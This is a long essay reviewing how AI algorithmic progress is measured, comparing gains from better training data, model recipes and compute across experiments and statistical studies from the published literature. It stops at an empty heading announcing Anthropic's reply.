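In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses at how leading companies, which don't compare their models with LSTMs, measure progress. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. It divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports a gain of about 3.3x.

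Part of this gain may come from the larger budget. Davidson wants to know how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing, which matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress. To correct for the larger budget, he proposes that the company train a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute its 2025 methods would have needed to match that model. If they would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5x.

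The correction is modest because compute grows only a few-fold from one model to the next. If compute triples in a year, the exponents from Gundlach and colleagues imply that the method Davidson describes overstates the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers by a factor of about 1.4. It overstates the gain from the post-2017 refinements, whose slopes are almost equal, by about 5%. Over a decade with a fixed baseline, the same effect can produce a factor of hundreds.

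Davidson has no inside knowledge of how companies make these calculations, and he asks them to publish the figures for smaller models. If his guess is right, the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM can't explain the gains companies report today, because both models in each comparison are transformers. The 4x yearly gain Amodei estimates would have to come from newer changes, such as better data, better mixtures of experts or the many small multipliers he describes.

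## Experiments that separate data from model design

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text the same while they changed the model, so their experiments can't show how much improvements in the text have contributed. Other researchers have kept the training recipe the same and changed only the text. Patel and Han varied both, which allows a direct comparison of the gains from each.

### How web pages become training text

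Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Extraction pulls the readable text out of each page's code and drops menus and advertisements. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Filtering removes pages that look useless, using simple rules or a classifier, a small model that scores each page. Mixing sets the proportions of web text, code, books and other sources. Developers also add synthetic text, which another language model has written, often by rephrasing a real page. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's outputs, so training on synthetic text counts as distillation when a stronger model wrote it.

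*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this work into a contest. Entrants select training text from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, or add their own sources, and train a standard transformer with a fixed recipe. The contest has five compute scales, from 2 × 10^19 to about 10^22 FLOP. The organizers ran 416 baseline experiments. The table gives some of their results on 22 tests, scored so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

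| Choice | Score with the alternative | Score with this choice | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better text extraction instead of Common Crawl's own | 20.7 | 24.1 | 1.4 billion |
| Adding a classifier to rule-based filters | 27.5 | 30.2 | 1.4 billion |
| Training the classifier to favor explanations and instructions instead of Wikipedia | 35.7 | 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
| Keeping the top 10% of pages instead of the top 20% | 38.7 | 41.0 | 6.9 billion |
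| Adding Wikipedia, books, code and papers to the filtered pages | 31.1 | 29.9 | 1.4 billion |

The best classifier was a crude one that looks at words and pairs of words. It beat a filter that prompted a language model to classify each page as helpful or not. Human judgments of quality also poorly predicted which pages would help in training. The organizers found good choices mainly by trying many, so this is a clear case of accumulated engineering.

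A model with 6.9 billion weights scored 44.1 after training on 138 billion tokens of the organizers' final dataset. The same model scored 41.9 after training on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, so selecting better data helped more than doubling the compute.

Li and colleagues also report that a longer run nearly matched Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, with 6.6 times less compute. That figure is a less reliable measure of data quality because Meta used its own recipe and trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. About 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of training compute, so much of Meta's extra compute did little to improve the model.

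### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

A contest with a fixed training recipe can't show whether data improved more than model design. In 2025, Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* proposed testing this by training an old and a new recipe on old data and on new data, with the same compute. Millidge strongly expected data to account for more of the improvement.

The essay's main example compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a much stronger model from Alibaba. Millidge describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical and credits the difference in performance almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which was more plentiful and much closer to what the tests measure. Because the amount of data also differed, the example doesn't isolate data quality. Anson Ho also uses the term "algorithmic progress", but concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver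 of AI progress* that it is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

Patel and Han ran a larger version of Millidge's experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in their optimizer settings, position encodings, normalization, activation functions and starting weights. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which has about 1 trillion English tokens.

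The study trained all 49 combinations once each at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. To measure gains in compute, it also trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, with at least three random seeds for each point. It used the same tokenizer and text length throughout, searched for the best balance of model size and training text for each combination, and adjusted the learning rate.

Loss on a shared test set would not compare the datasets fairly, because a model gets a lower loss when its training text resembles the test text. Testing each model on text from its own dataset would be no fairer, since some text is easier to predict.

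Loss and test scores can move in opposite directions. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to pick web pages that resembled a small high-quality collection. Language models trained on more strictly filtered pages generally answered science questions better. With some collections, though, they predicted the high-quality text itself less well than models trained on unfiltered pages.

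Patel and Han therefore used ten tests from *OLMES* (2024), a standard for testing models with mostly multiple-choice questions on science, common sense and factual knowledge. They calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the same score.

| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
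| Both | 1.57x | about 15x |

The last total, which compounds the yearly figure over six years, is only a third of the 44x from multiplying the two separate gains. Patel and Han still describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe and one for each dataset explains 88% of the variance in scores across the 49 combinations. The rest is a mix of interaction and noise.

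Effects that add up in test scores would multiply in compute if every tenfold increase in compute raised the score by the same amount, but real curves bend, so they may not. If both separate gains start from the 2019 system, adding the new recipe after the new data gives a gain of only about 1.25x (15 / 12), and adding the data after the recipe gives about 4x. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 7.0x for data and 2.1x for recipes. Data's share is then about 72% on a log scale, compared with 66% from the separate gains. The order changes the size of each gain a lot, but data's gain is larger than the recipe's in both orders.

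Some results are odd. For example, the recipe from GPT-NeoX, a later open model, did worse than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, though it did better at smaller budgets. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests. They also warn that the recipe gains are less certain than the error bars indicate, because they tuned little besides the learning rate, and that other recipes or datasets could have changed the result.

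### Larger models and looser filters

Patel and Han's models were tiny by current standards, and small models may benefit most from filtering. Millidge explains in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) that a model learns common patterns before rare ones. On ordinary web text, it picks up forum styles and celebrity gossip long before any serious mathematics. Filtering lets a model learn the useful patterns even if it is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn everything else first.

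*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did better with filtering. Models with 330 million weights or more did better with the raw sample if they trained long enough, with many passes through the same text. Large models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words.

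However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive would work better than training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. They expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study involving Apple researchers, found a faster shift toward keeping more text. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10^20 FLOP, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10^23. If the study's fitted rule held, filtering would stop helping at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. But the study started from text that had already been cleaned and deduplicated, whereas Mohri's team started from almost raw web pages. Both projections also extrapolate from runs far below the predicted crossover.

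The advantage of good data lasts over a fair range of model sizes. In the DataComp-LM experiments, the ranking of ten datasets on models with 412 million weights largely held on models with 6.9 billion weights, which used almost 300 times as much compute. The correlation between the scores at the two sizes was 0.84. The 12x gain is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of small models, though it may shrink at the scale of leading ones.

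### Training text that resembles the tests

Dataset builders often use benchmarks to decide what counts as good text. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe building the newest dataset in Patel and Han's comparison. They added candidate text to the last stage of training a model with 1 billion weights and checked whether its test scores rose. Text that raised the scores served as examples of good text for the classifier. These examples included instructions with answers and educational text that language models had written. A dataset chosen this way should do well on multiple-choice tests.

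The Apple study went further and selected web pages that resembled the practice questions of ten standard tests. Training on these pages took 4.7 times less compute to match the scores reached with unfiltered text. The reduction ranged from 10.4x on a set of school science questions to 1.8x on Winogrande, a test of language understanding. On 39 other tests, the model averaged 44.2, below the 46.3 of a model trained with the DataComp-LM filter, so part of its gain came from specializing in the ten target tests.

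When pages were instead selected to resemble those 39 tests, results on the original ten were still slightly better than with the DataComp-LM filter, so good selection also has broader benefits. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gains either. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, their model's score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

The choice of tests probably also explains why the Pile, a later dataset with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText in Patel and Han's comparison. Few of their test questions cover such material. Patel and Han expect that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different results, so the 12x figure applies to answering fairly easy questions in English, not to ability in general.

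### Synthetic text and borrowed compute

Patel and Han could have underestimated data progress because they did not test synthetic text as training data and most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone when the data budget was large. Rephrased text alone was no faster. DatologyAI, which sells data services, claims in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its synthetic text trains models up to 7.7 times faster than open web data.

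Such gains can hide the cost of the model that wrote the text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge for the rewriting itself:

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

Here N is the number of weights in the new model, D its training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and N_r the number of weights in the model that rewrites them. The second term covers reading each original and writing the new version. Rewriting can take more compute than training when the new model is small, but it took less than 2% of the compute budget for the team's largest model, which has 22 billion weights. The best share of rewrites therefore rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22.

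The formula still leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, which was about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or eleven times the compute used to train the new model. The rewriter had also learned from specialized mathematics and code data that the new model was never trained on directly, which may be why rewrites helped most in those subjects. Counting only the new model's compute would attribute the whole improvement to greater efficiency, though some of it came from the rewriter's training. If many new models share one rewriter, each model's share of that extra compute is smaller.

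In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of this outside help by using a rewriter the same size as the new model and trained on the same 5 billion tokens. At every size up to 3 billion weights, models trained on mixtures that included rewrites still beat the best model trained on natural text alone. Rewriting can therefore help a model learn more from a fixed amount of text, and the gain does not depend entirely on having a stronger model to do the rewriting. This could count as progress in data or in algorithms, depending largely on how the terms are defined, because the new text comes from a new method.

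### Removing the limits on scale

The 3.7x for model recipes comes from a test at 10^19 FLOP, which captures almost none of the benefit of a component that keeps a model working at a million times that budget. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove obstacles to using more compute, and that lowering the loss at a fixed budget is secondary. Patel and Han agree, and caution against reading their result as proof that work on models mattered less.

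Residual connections are one of Millidge's examples. In a plain stack of layers, each layer multiplies the signal from the one before. If every layer enlarged the signal by 10%, 100 layers would enlarge it almost 14,000-fold, and if every layer shrank it by 10%, less than 0.003% would remain. Residual connections largely avoid this by adding each layer's output to its input. QK-Norm prevents a different failure, in which attention scores grow until training becomes unstable. Millidge says it hardly affects the loss of small models but is vital for large ones.

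Other changes save memory or time. To generate each new token, a transformer has to fetch the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, and chips fetch data much more slowly than they calculate. Grouped-query attention reduces the amount to fetch by letting several attention heads share keys and values. Millidge credits it and related methods with extending usable text lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Byrnes similarly argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that beyond a fairly short length, the original transformer's memory demands would leave the chips almost idle. Yet multi-query attention, a more extreme form of sharing, appeared to make things worse in Sanderson and colleagues' small-model tests, with gains below 1x.

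FlashAttention makes long texts practical without reducing the operation count. Mixtures of experts do improve measured efficiency, but Millidge values them mainly for their storage capacity. The largest dense models have hundreds of billions of weights, while the largest mixtures have about 10 trillion and use only a fraction of them for each token.

In "Scaling is Subtler than it Seems", Millidge lists five things that must all work before extra compute reliably helps: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the computing infrastructure. If a problem with any one of them can make a large run fail, removing any one in an ablation at that scale would make it seem responsible for the entire gain. This makes it hard to credit the success of large models mainly to the transformer or to better data.

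The argument rests mostly on practical experience, though, and neither Millidge nor Patel and Han trained an old recipe at a large scale to find where it fails. The closest evidence is Patel and Han's report that their version of GPT-3's recipe was sometimes unstable on the Pile even at small budgets. Millidge also suspects that most obstacles begin as small inefficiencies and grow with scale. If so, the gain from newer recipes should rise with compute. Repeating Patel and Han's experiment at larger budgets, as they suggest, would show whether it does.

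## Statistical estimates from published models

Experiments can test only a few changes at a few sizes. Published models cover a much broader range, but comparisons between them are far less controlled. Researchers have used the scores, dates and training compute of these models in two ways to estimate how fast methods improve.

One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to fix a score and track the least compute anyone needs to reach it. If the least compute needed for some accuracy fell from 10^20 FLOP to 10^19 over three years, methods became ten times as efficient, or about 2.2x a year. The other way is to fit a formula to many models that predicts performance from compute, data and release date. Any improvement associated with later release dates, after controlling for compute and data, counts as algorithmic progress.

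### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, compared networks at a fixed score, AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. They trained AlexNet and most of the later networks from public code and noted when each first reached that accuracy. The table shows how each network that set a new record saved compute.

| Network | Saving from fewer passes through the data | Saving per pass | Total saving |
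|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 3.8x | 5.5x | 21x |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period. No single step on this list reduced compute by more than a factor of 4.3. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including batch normalization, residual connections, sparser layers and automated architecture search, but they measured few of them separately. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target reduced compute by a factor of 2.1.

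The 44x estimate depends on fairly arbitrary details. AlexNet gained only 0.3 points of accuracy in the last 28 of its 90 passes through the data. If its inventors had stopped after 62 passes, the estimate would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also trained the later networks with a smoother learning-rate schedule but kept the original schedule for AlexNet. The smoother schedule often reduced the compute needed to reach the target by a factor of two to four, about as much as most steps in the table.

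The measurement starts with AlexNet, which is its most serious gap for the question of landmarks. No earlier system had reached 79.1%, so the 44x figure excludes AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown suspect that first-time achievements like this account for more progress than the later savings, but a fixed-score method cannot count them.

### Compute, data and date in image recognition

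The choice of target score can greatly change the estimated rate of progress. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu applied the fixed-score method to published ImageNet models. For a top-1 accuracy of 60%, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction a year. For 88%, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be about a 250,000-fold reduction a year. Few models reach 88%, and the first to do so may use far more compute than necessary, so the next few can make progress look extremely fast.

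Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred to fit a formula to models of all accuracies. Its central part is a measure of effective compute:

effective compute = constant + 0.154 × ln(compute) + 0.159 × (year − 2012)

One year of progress has the same effect as raising ln(compute) by 0.159 / 0.154 ≈ 1.03, or multiplying compute by about 2.8. Across refits of the formula to many random resamples of the data, the compute needed halved every nine months on average, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

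They then used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement between pairs of well-known networks:

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms and compute are estimated to have contributed about equally to progress from AlexNet to the vision transformer. Algorithms account for a larger share of the early progress than of the later progress. Their share could have fallen because compute grew faster, even if researchers kept producing ideas at the same rate. "Data" here means only the number of training images, so gains from better labels or a better choice of images would count as algorithmic progress.

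### The 22,000x estimate for language models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on three standard text collections. Their preferred formula adds time to a scaling law:

L = A × e^(−at) / N^α + B × e^(−bt) / D^β

As in the Chinchilla formula, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, while t is the time in years. The rates a and b measure how quickly each weight and each token becomes more effective. The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit.

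The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a much wider 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of between about 1.5 and 64 each year.

The well-known total of 22,000x is an extrapolation from this rate. If compute needs halve every 7.5 months, they halve 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000x between two models in their data, partly because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute to make the comparison possible. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. The team's Shapley analysis gives compute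 a larger share, between 60% and 95%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the effect of one landmark, the transformer. They added a term that lowers the predicted loss by a fixed percentage if the model is a transformer, and the best fit was 4.6%. This is equivalent to about 7.2x more compute, with an interval from 3.3x to 46x, or nearly two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with 352x at 2023 compute budgets. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a fixed percentage captures little of an advantage that grows with scale.

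If the transformer had started a lasting acceleration, the rate of progress might also have changed around its release. Ho and colleagues split the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared the pace before and after each split. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017, but the other four splits showed little difference. The team does not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, and warns that its data could easily miss a moderate one.

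### What "algorithms" includes

Both papers measure algorithmic progress indirectly. The term for the date is a residual, which captures every improvement over the years that the measured inputs don't explain. Ho and colleagues count training tokens but don't measure their quality, so they can't separate better text from better use of the same text. Their residual also includes better tuning, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and any drift toward more favorable test procedures.

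Some of the residual may come from errors in the compute figures. When a paper doesn't report its compute, Erdil and Besiroglu sometimes estimate it from training time and the chips' peak speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed. If better software actually got them to 45%, training used 50% more compute than estimated, and the benefit of the extra compute would count as algorithmic progress.

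Better data may be the largest part of the residual, since newer datasets saved more compute than newer model recipes in Patel and Han's experiments. But Patel and Han scored their models on test questions, while Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, where the split between data and model recipes could be quite different.

A residual also cannot show whether progress came from one large idea or a hundred small ones. A hundred improvements of 5% each multiply to about 130x (1.05^100), and a single discovery could produce the same gain. These papers would report a steady yearly gain in either case, because their main formulas allow only a constant rate. The smooth exponential curves are therefore an assumption, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn readers not to conclude from their results that the pace was constant. Even a sudden discovery would look gradual in the data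 if developers took several years to adopt it.

### When developers with better methods choose different budgets

The formulas also assume that every developer's methods are equally good in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can distort the estimated rate:

1. Some developers have better methods than others at the same date, but the dataset doesn't record whose are better.
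2. Developers see how well their methods work in small experiments before they decide how much data and compute to use. Their budgets therefore probably depend on the quality of their methods.
3. If developers with better methods choose bigger budgets, the fit credits some of their skill to scale. Scale then looks more powerful than it is, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low.
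4. If developers with better methods choose smaller budgets, perhaps because they can lead the market without a huge training run, the estimate comes out too high.

Suppose two companies train models in the same year. One uses ten times as much compute as the other and methods that are three times as efficient, so its model performs as if it had 30 times the other's compute. A researcher who assumes the methods are equally efficient will attribute the whole performance gap to the tenfold difference in compute. Growth in compute will then seem to explain more of the improvement from year to year, so less of it will be attributed to the date.

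To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 language study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% a year when better methods went with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

Nobody knows which way the correlation runs, but Whitfill offers one clue. Experiments that hold the method fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for training data, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. The compute needed would then halve every six years instead of every eight months, which means it would fall by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

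This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two exponents come from different formulas. The formula fitted to the experiments includes a floor for the loss, and Ho and colleagues' preferred formula does not. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and more data lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.35. The part above the floor has halved, but the whole loss has fallen by only 22%, so a formula without a floor needs a much smaller exponent to describe the same improvement. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor hardly changed their halving times. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and accepts that the exponents could differ for many reasons. The simulation is stronger evidence that the published intervals are too narrow.

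### Separating companies from the field

One partial remedy is to let each company have its own level of efficiency. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing:

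ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + leftover

The period term measures progress shared across the field. It has one value for each of three time spans, which applies to every model released in that span. It rose by 0.692 between the first span and the last. Dividing by 0.789 gives the equivalent increase in log₁₀(compute), so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5, or by very roughly 3.5 a year.

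The company terms vary more. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft about 60 times. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that these companies may have had no advantage. Among models from the same company, after allowing for compute and date, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

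Mertens and colleagues then split two changes into these components. One is the rise in the best score from Llama 2 70B's to GPT-4.5's. The other is the fall in the size of the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The figures are changes in the left side of the formula.

| Component | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
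|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85% while the compute used to reach it grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would have been more than enough to explain the rise. Among small models, compute fell 50-fold with no loss in performance, and shared and company-specific improvements contributed about equally. The same formula therefore supports scale as the explanation for progress among the strongest models and better methods as the explanation among small ones.

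OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the 5,000-fold figure depends on an outside estimate. If that estimate were ten times too high, compute would contribute about 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the total. The conclusion about the best models also held when the team excluded all models whose compute figures came from such estimates.

The 7.5x for shared progress is much less robust. The period term was already 0.702 in the middle span, so all of the measured progress came before the last span. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the formula to only the 122 models from major developers, and those coefficients imply a shared gain of about 2.2x, which is not clearly different from no gain. The gain is 1.7x for the smaller half of those models and 51x for the larger half. Extra compute raised scores less among the larger models, so the fit attributes more of the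 improvement to the date.

Most of the 809 models are adapted versions of 211 base models, so the sample is also less varied than it appears. The company advantage is a residual too, so some of what looks like secret technique could be better data or compute used elsewhere. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets and larger "teacher" models among its possible sources, and their formula leaves out the compute used to train the teachers.

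### Why the yearly rates range from 1.1x to 300x

A single test like MMLU-Pro covers only a few years before the best models approach a perfect score. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and a different team put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model has a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. The team then related capability to compute:

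capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within the same family, because they share a training recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

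But the three Llama generations gave 4x, 5x and 20x when the team used them one at a time. The 20x comes from Llama 3.1, whose larger versions gained less from their extra compute, and the team doesn't know why. If compute buys less, more of the same overall improvement must come from something else. The paper also reports several other methods:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
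| k from the Llama families | 6x |
| k from all models, progress among the most capable | 2.7x |
| k from all models, progress among the most efficient | 3.5x |
| One regression on compute and date | 20x |
| Least compute at a fixed capability | 2x to 400x, median about 10x |

Estimating k from all models probably gives too low a rate, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes gains from better methods to compute. The fixed-capability method has few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

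Ho later reviewed this literature for Epoch AI. The estimates for language models run from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error ranges. Ho's best guess is 10x, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. This guess covers all of training, including post-training, although there is too little public data to measure post-training progress properly.

Ho is somewhat reassured that several methods point to efficiency gains of several times a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because they share many weaknesses, including uncertain compute figures and tests that developers may have trained their models to do well on. Ho also finds a gain of 10x a year hard to reconcile with the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not very different. The models came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a nearly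 million-fold gain in efficiency. Ho suspects that better data and gains that grow with scale account for most of the difference.

### Similar rates for different things

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes warns against treating the similarity of three estimates as independent confirmation of one trend. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that compute needs halve every eight months. Amodei's guess of 4x a year is equivalent to halving every six months. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper, puts efficiency gains at 3x a year, or halving every seven and a half months.

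Byrnes argues that these estimates measure different things. The 2024 estimate measures the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, and may largely reflect the transformer's growing advantage at scale. Amodei's figure also includes engineering that gets more out of the chips. *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running a finished model, not of training one. Byrnes attributes most of the decline in that cost to distillation, since a small model can learn from a better large model each year. Running a model of a given quality can therefore get cheaper even if nobody has found a better way to train the large one.

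Byrnes tests this view on nanochat, which by 2026 had cut the cost of matching GPT-2 about 600-fold from its 2019 level, halving it every nine months. This is close to the other rates. Byrnes suggests the 600x could consist of 6x from cheaper hardware, 8x from better data, 2.5x from fitting the software to the chips, and only 5x from better learning algorithms. A 5x gain over seven years is about 26% a year.

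Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the other three because they seemed plausible and multiplied to the right total. A split with 10x from algorithms and 4x from data would fit the total equally well.

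## Loss curves from the laboratories and the arrival of reasoning models

Outside estimates of progress depend on guesses about how much compute developers used. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published some of their own measurements of pretraining loss. These help separate gains made in pretraining from gains made afterwards, but they don't show which changes produced either.

### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

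On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's loss figures for 13 base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. All were tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and use it to inform common safety standards.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
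|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is e^(−loss), a geometric average. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply. The other figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

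Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

The factor of seven is so large partly because the loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. At 0.022 a year, it would fall by less than 0.09 in four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by about 0.08. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The big improvements began with GPT-5.3.

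### Explanations for the faster fall

Part of the change could come from how the loss was measured. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The test text is also all code, so adding more code to the training mix would by itself lower the loss.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes their losses per token harder to compare. If the new tokens covered 5% more text on average, the loss per token would rise by about 5% with no change in the model's ability, enough to hide a real gain. The change came in 2024, so it can't account for a sharp fall in 2026.

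A bigger gap is that the chart leaves out training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the chart but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without those figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs. Estimating the compute from the losses doesn't help much, because the estimate depends heavily on the loss floor, which OpenAI has not published for this text. If OpenAI's models followed the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 7 times the compute with no floor and about 130 times with a floor of 0.5.

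Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss several explanations, but gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, complains that they left out the most ordinary one. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements, but the company couldn't use them in a successful large run. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger runs could then have followed quickly, because the company had more chips than its earlier models had used.

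gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. It fits the dates, and it matters a good deal for the choice between landmarks and refinements. A sharp bend in a loss curve looks like the mark of a breakthrough, but dozens of modest improvements could produce the same bend if a company had to hold them back and then released them together. Pachocki's own outlook leans the other way. According to overfeed.news, he thinks a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" is conceivable as soon as 2027.

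### Anthropic's reply

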